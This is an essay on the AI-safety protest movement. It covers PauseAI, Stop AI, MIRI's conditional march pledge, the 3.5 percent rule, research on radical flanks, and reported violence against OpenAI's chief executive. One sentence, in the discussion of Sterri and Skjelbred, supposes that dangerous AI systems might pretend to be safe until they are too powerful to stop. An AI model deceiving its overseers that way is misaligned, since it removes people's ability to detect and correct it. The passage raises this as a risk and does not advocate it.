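The warnings made that September attracted more attention. On 8 September Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Two days later Leo Gao, a researcher with five years at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". Within the week the chief executives of both companies had also issued warnings. Irreplaceable displayed all of these quotations on the sign-up page for its October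 walkout.

Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) appeared on 16 September. The next morning, about two dozen people protested outside Dreamforce, a big technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). A Thursday morning is a bad time for a protest, and the organisers had had little more than a week to make use of the news. Even so, many AI workers live in the city, and some of them had said days earlier that their work might kill everyone.

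The warnings had some effect. PauseAI's sign-ups jumped, and its November march in London was perhaps three times the size of February's. This fits Social Change Lab's view that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements, since tripling a crowd of 300 produces only 900. But the growth may have had other causes, and the November count is uncertain. The September news may also have been too weak to test the theory, since expert warnings are unlike a meltdown and Geoffrey Hinton had given a similar warning in 2023.

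The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred think campaigners would be unwise to wait for a better trigger. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, they respond to a proposal by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that people worried about AI should use accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous research. They argue that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one might come too late for protest to help. There may also be no warning at all, if dangerous systems pretend to be safe until they are powerful enough to stop.

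Sterri and Skjelbred expect job losses to mobilise people better, because unions already exist and mass unemployment is hard to dismiss as a glitch. They add that the losses would have to be rapid, because if jobs disappear gradually, workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills, as people in the American focus groups did. They consider whether campaigners should let automation speed up to provoke a backlash, a strategy they admit is ethically dubious. It could also backfire, since workers would have little reason to trust allies who had wanted them to lose their jobs.

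### A shortage of organisation

Until recently, most people who worried about extinction from AI became researchers, advised officials or took jobs at AI companies rather than trying to organise the public. In a 2025 report quoted by Transformer, Social Change Lab described this advocacy as expert-driven and "disconnected from broader public energy". The approach had looked sensible because it produced results. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in 2023, and the British government set up an institute to test advanced models. Then President Trump cancelled the order. If Meyer's account of the freeze also applies to AI, experts who lose influence this way can be expected to start appealing to the public, and the September warnings may be an early sign of this.

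Temperament may also have played a part. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said the group's protests were small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

The report, *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), puts civic groups' share of global AI funding at less than 0.1 percent. The global total includes enormous sums for computers and buildings, and a thousandth of 100 billion dollars is still 100 million, so the percentage alone doesn't show that these groups are short of money. PauseAI's spending is better evidence: Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, say that the group had spent under 600,000 dollars in three years, across more than 15 countries. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports the AI industry,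 started in August 2025 with over 100 million dollars, according to Transformer. Lack of money is hardly the whole explanation, though, since Thunberg began her protest with little more than a placard.

Rogers and colleagues also found the movement divided between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. Climate campaigners disagree about many things, but Rogers told Transformer that they share the aim of slowing and reversing global warming. Illustrators who want to be paid for their work and researchers who fear superintelligence have no shared aim that is as easy to state. PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together in London in February 2026, but separately at the end of the year.

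Social ties affect who takes part, even among people who are already committed. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applications for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, and compared 720 volunteers who went with 239 who applied and then withdrew. Both groups believed strongly in the cause. Those who went had more experience of activism and more friends who were also going. A summer in Mississippi was far more dangerous than a march through London, so friends may matter less for an ordinary demonstration, though nervous first-time marchers probably still want company.

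Organisers are now trying to build networks of this kind. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, was a partner in the October walkout and hopes to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election. Most of the walkout's partners lean left, and Irreplaceable lists no church or other religious body among them. On Maar's account of the freeze, that is a large gap. It might not be hard to fill, since Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical to AI in 2026.

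The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants an international ban on superintelligence, has tried to overcome the lack of organisation with a conditional pledge. People promise to march in Washington only if 100,000 others promise too. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the pledge page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says that a small march can send the wrong message. MIRI tells supporters that the threshold means "you can be sure your presence will count".

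Suppose a trip to Washington costs someone 200 dollars, and they value being part of a huge march at 300 dollars and a small one at nothing. If they think there is a 10 percent chance of a huge march, they should decline an ordinary invitation, because they would pay 200 dollars for an expected benefit of 30. With the conditional pledge, they pay only if the march will be huge. Their expected gain is 10 percent of 100 dollars, or 10 dollars, so they should sign.

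The pledge removes the fear that few others will turn up, but it does not fully solve the free-rider problem. A selfish person who cares only about stopping superintelligence could still stay home and let the other 100,000 march. The pledge works best for people who want to take part in something large, but nothing forces them to keep it.

By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1 percent of the target. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, written when the count was 711, the page's designer hoped that passing 1,000 would make the march seem possible and attract more people. There was little sign of that by May. But MIRI had made little effort to promote the march, and the count predates the September warnings.

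Some readers of the designer's post suggested starting with a march of 10,000, since a successful protest encourages people to come to the next one. The designer replied that a march of that size would take nearly as much work as a larger one, and that famous supporters might not agree to help twice. The history of other movements supports the readers' suggestion, since Freeze activists started with voters in three districts and the climate strikes began with one teenager.

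### Whether to build a movement at all

Some people who take AI risk seriously think their colleagues should not build a popular movement, which may help explain why so few tried. Leicht argued in 2025 that good safety policy changes with the technology, while a movement needs a fixed demand. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have been useless within a couple of years. Members might see any change of demand as a betrayal and could drift towards easier causes, such as opposition to technology companies in general.

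Leicht also thinks organising could damage existing support. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. In Leicht's view, senators were persuaded partly because public opposition to the ban looked genuine. If wealthy donors had been paying to create a movement, the industry could have dismissed that opposition as manufactured. Opponents would also blame experts for anything foolish the protesters did. Leicht would prefer campaigns by narrow groups, such as artists concerned about copyright.

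The freeze faced a similar accusation in 1982, when Reagan suggested that foreign agents were manipulating the movement. Voters still approved nearly all of that autumn's freeze questions. The accusation evidently did not ruin the movement, although it had bishops and admirals to vouch for it.

Da Rui and Fournes, who work for PauseAI, accept that a movement can drift and say they have designed theirs to prevent it. Local chapters must follow a charter, and the central organisation can take away their right to use the name. PauseAI asks for a pause because a movement needs one clear demand, and it leaves the policy details to specialists. Da Rui and Fournes argue that experts need a movement behind them. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think a sudden event could provide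 that support, but only if a movement already exists to channel it.

Da Rui and Fournes wrote partly to raise money, and Bricmont is only one politician. Their safeguards may also keep crowds small, because PauseAI avoids association with the general anti-AI sentiment that motivates many of the people most likely to march. By contrast, Irreplaceable's October walkout appealed to concerns about jobs, privacy and the climate as well as extinction, but its rally outside OpenAI was also tiny. The organisation was then about two months old.

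## The view that a committed minority is enough

Some activists think the AI movement could win even if most people who worry about AI never join. If they are right, a turnout of only a thousand is less of a problem than it seems. They draw on the 3.5 percent rule and on research into how some members' more extreme tactics affect a movement's moderate groups.

Stop AI, the San Francisco group whose members have blocked OpenAI's doors, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently and destroy existing general-purpose models as capable as GPT-4. In their published proposal, its members plan to stop AI development by using civil disobedience and ordinary protests to "hit that 3.5% population threshold", which would take millions of Americans. They also write that a small group could "very easily" stop it by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI offices and data centres. This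 would take far fewer people, since a few hundred could keep blocking doors until the police had arrested them all.

### Where the 3.5 percent figure comes from

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. All of them tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying power or win independence for a territory. The researchers counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak and had clearly helped bring about the result. By that standard, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

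Chenoweth announced the 3.5 percent rule in a 2013 talk, after noticing that no campaign in the data had failed once that share of the population took part. According to an overview from Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists, Chenoweth measured participation by the number of people at a campaign's largest event, usually a mass demonstration. A movement that brought 1 percent of the population onto the streets every month for a year would therefore count as 1 percent, not 12.

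Crowds that large can disrupt the economy, and they are a sign that many more sympathisers stayed at home. They may also persuade government employees to change sides. Chenoweth (2025), in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, gave the example of Serbia in 2000, where police who were ordered to fire on unarmed demonstrators outside parliament pretended not to hear. The comparable group at an AI company may be its engineers, because the company depends on them.

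Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the rule a tendency, not a law. More than 6 percent of Bahrain's population joined the uprising that began in 2011, but the monarchy survived with the help of Saudi troops. An unbroken run of successes was also weaker evidence for the rule than it sounded. If 20 campaigns had passed the threshold and each had a 10 percent chance of failing, there would still be about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) that all of them would succeed.

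Chenoweth adds that most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. This may encourage a small movement, but Chenoweth thinks momentum, organisation and good leadership probably matter as much as numbers, and that movements often need them before they can draw a huge crowd. The campaigns in the data also took place before anyone had heard of the rule, so nobody knows whether it will hold for activists who aim for 3.5 percent, perhaps by advertising one enormous march without the years of organising that preceded earlier ones.

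### Whether the rule applies to AI

The threshold is roughly 12 million people in the United States, which has a population of about 342 million, and 2.4 million in Britain, which has about 69 million.

| Protest | People | Share of the national population |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, London, November 2026 | about 1,000 | 0.0014% |
| Nuclear freeze, New York, 1982 | about 1 million | 0.4% |
| No Kings, United States, October 2025 | nearly 7 million | 2% |
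| Cruise missiles, The Hague, 1983 | about 550,000 | 3.8% |

To reach the threshold, PauseAI would need 2,400 marches the size of its largest, all on the same day. Even the nuclear freeze march drew only about an eighth of the American threshold.

The Dutch protest in The Hague passed the threshold, and 3.75 million people signed a petition against the American missiles, but the government agreed to take them in November 1985. The missiles never arrived, because the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed two years later abolished them. This does not count as an exception to the rule, since the marchers wanted to change a policy, not overthrow anyone. But a demand to stop building a dangerous technology looks much more like the Dutch demand than like a revolution.

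Stop AI avoids this difficulty by calling the American government "tyrannical because they refuse to protect us against the harms of AI". Its members add that they cite the figure only to show the power of peaceful protest. Still, a president could ban advanced AI and stay in office, while a dictator can't satisfy a crowd that wants him gone without giving up power.

Extinction Rebellion made the same leap a few years earlier. In *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, Matthews (2020) argued that the group had taken a finding mostly about the overthrow of autocrats and applied it to liberal democracies. Matthews, a member of Extinction Rebellion in New Zealand who wanted it to succeed, worried that the rule had led the group towards mass disruption and away from strategies that might work better in a democracy. In January 2023 the British branch said it would stop using public disruption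 as its main tactic and try to gather a big, peaceful crowd outside Parliament. Tens of thousands of people came that April, but the government did not give in to their demands.

David Meyer, the sociologist who studied the freeze, raises a more basic objection in *The 3.5% fallacy*, published on Politics Outdoors before the No Kings protests of October 2025. For so many people to protest peacefully, a country would probably need tolerant or incompetent police, broad public support for the cause and help from major institutions. These conditions would help a movement even if fewer people marched, so the size of the crowd may be partly a sign that the movement is already winning. Meyer thinks turnout matters, but he expects the result to depend more on what the marchers do in the days that follow.

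Chenoweth and Sooyeon Kang have collected data on reform campaigns about wages, the environment, racial justice and similar causes. In the 2025 talk, Chenoweth said that these campaigns have failed more and more often over the past couple of decades. The share that won everything they asked for stayed roughly flat, while fewer won significant partial concessions. This is especially bad news for AI campaigners, because a partial concession, such as compulsory safety testing, is probably the most that a small movement could hope for.

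### How radicals can help or harm moderates

Stop AI's other plan, to barricade offices, needs far fewer people. It could work directly, by making AI development too difficult, though a company can usually have a doorway cleared within hours. It could also work indirectly, by changing how the public sees the rest of the movement. Researchers call the part of a movement with the most extreme tactics or demands its radical flank. A radical flank might make moderates seem reasonable by comparison, or it might make the whole movement seem dangerous.

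Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). He concluded that the rise of more radical Black organisations had led white donors to give more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. But the history can't show which came first. Activists sometimes turn to radical tactics because moderates are already getting most of the attention, so the radicals may appear to have caused a success that came before them.

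To get around this problem, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two experiments with 2,772 people. In the larger one, participants read about an invented climate group. Some read that its activists organised peaceful marches, and others that they damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everybody then read the same description of a second, peaceful group. Average support for the second group was 73 points out of 100 among people who had read about the stone-throwing, and 69 among those who had not. Willingness to go to one of its events or sign its petition was 53 points, compared with 49. These gaps are real but small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary.

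The researchers also varied the first group's demands. Some participants read that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and others that it wanted to phase fossil fuels out of cars and heating over 15 years. This made no difference to support for the peaceful group. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI could make PauseAI look sensible only through its tactics, not through its wish to destroy existing models.

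In both experiments, extreme tactics made people like the group that used them much less. Nylund and colleagues found the same in studies of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). But they found no evidence that blockades and spray paint reduced support for the climate movement in general.

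The best-known evidence from a real protest concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. For a week in November 2022, its members stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab had YouGov question the same 1,415 people just before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established, moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The journal *Nature Sustainability* published the study in 2024.

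The before-and-after survey had no comparison group, and that year's United Nations climate summit began during the same fortnight, so the summit could explain the change. The researchers reply that the summit should also have affected support for climate policies, whereas growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for those policies. This is a reasonable answer, although it means the protest may have won support for an organisation but not for its policies.

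The effect was also smaller than the headline suggests. For each extra point of awareness, support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.09 points. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so the protest would account for a rise in support of about 0.02 points. Support actually rose by 0.06 points, so even if the link is entirely causal, the protest explains only about a third of the increase.

A later experiment casts some doubt on claims of a larger effect. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reported that a violent flank raised support for a peaceful group campaigning about university catering by half a standard deviation. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the experiment with 127 Americans and found an effect of only 0.03 standard deviations. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.4. That range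 excludes the large effect that Dasch and colleagues found, but not the small one in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. Detecting an effect as small as theirs would take about 1,600 people.

Whether moderates benefit from radical action may depend on how they respond to it. In *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, radical climate activists increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. The degree of violence probably matters too. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found both benefits and harm to moderates, and concluded that harm was more likely when radicals used violence. A researcher who led another study discussed there thinks that Germany's Last Generation did more harm than good just by blocking roads,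 because Germans care so much about their cars.

Insulate Britain is a favourite example of a radical flank that worked. Its members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. Most of the public disliked them for it, and the group announced that it had failed. Social Change Lab's research credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, according to Transformer, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. But Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and gas prices soared, which gave millions of people another reason to want insulation. Stop AI's claim that roadblocks won Just Stop Oil's demand has a similar weakness. The Labour Party promised in 2023 to issue no new oil and gas licences and came to power a year later, but it had an ambitious climate programme and might have made the promise anyway.

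### Radical tactics in the AI movement

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He had co-founded Stop AI and left the group a month earlier. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started another hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Morgan (2026) reports that neither company responded, although Business Insider and The Verge covered the strikes. Trazzi, who had been to a small PauseAI protest, told Transformer that a company would never feel pressure from something that lasted one day.

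Two people on hunger strike can evidently get news coverage that an ordinary protest by two people would struggle to get. But the strikes also show that attention doesn't necessarily bring large crowds. Trazzi went on to organise a Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

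Stop AI's civil disobedience has also carried legal risk. Police arrested Reichstadter and two other protesters in February 2025 for blocking OpenAI's doors, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. That November, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage at an event and handed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a subpoena to appear at the protesters' trial. The incident was excellent publicity for a group of Stop AI's size.

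The publicity later that month was much worse. At a meeting, Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other co-founder, asked for access to the group's money and hit the group's leader several times when members refused. According to the leader, Kirchner had told them that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". The group expelled Kirchner, who then disappeared. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that callers warned police of a threat to "murder people" in San Francisco, and OpenAI locked down its offices there. According to Morgan, a member of Stop AI had called the police as a precaution, and members said they knew of no specific threat. Nobody attacked the offices, and Kirchner was still missing three months later.

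Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters during an alleged attempt to break in. The suspect's backpack reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Moreno-Gama had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had set a date for a preliminary hearing, so no court had yet ruled on the accusation. Within two days of the fire, police also arrested two people over shots fired at the same house, then released them while the investigation continued. Neither had any reported connection to Moreno-Gama.

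PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack". It had long followed the approach that the Austrian experiment supports, and its rules forbid members to break the law. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune that the founders of Stop AI had wanted to break the law and that "I kicked them out". Even so, Fortune's article presented both groups as facing questions after the attack. Readers who had never heard of either group would probably remember that two anti-AI groups with similar names were somehow involved.

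The attack doesn't seem to have ruined PauseAI, which held its largest march seven months later. That march also followed the September warnings about AI, so it can't show whether the attack lost the group any supporters. Some people cheered the attack on social media, but comments under a news story are weak evidence of what most people thought.

Moderates who hope to benefit from a radical flank are at a serious disadvantage if the public barely knows them. Britons had known Friends of the Earth for half a century before protesters climbed gantries over the M25. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that the public's usual response to the field is "Who are you guys?" Social Change Lab itself suggested that the effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily tell the factions apart.

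The climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues does suggest that an unknown group can benefit, since its peaceful group was invented. But every participant read about that group minutes after reading about the radical one, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have favoured a positive result. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) point out in *Do Words Matter?* that people often see a single news report about a single protest and have no moderate group to compare it with. For the comparison to help PauseAI, a journalist writing about a blockade would also have to mention PauseAI and explain how it differs.

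No published study seems to have tested whether a radical flank helps or harms moderate groups campaigning about AI. An experiment with invented groups would be cheap, but repeating the motorway survey would be harder because it depends on a protest that most of the public notices. After Just Stop Oil's week of protest on the M25, 92 percent of respondents said they had heard of the group.
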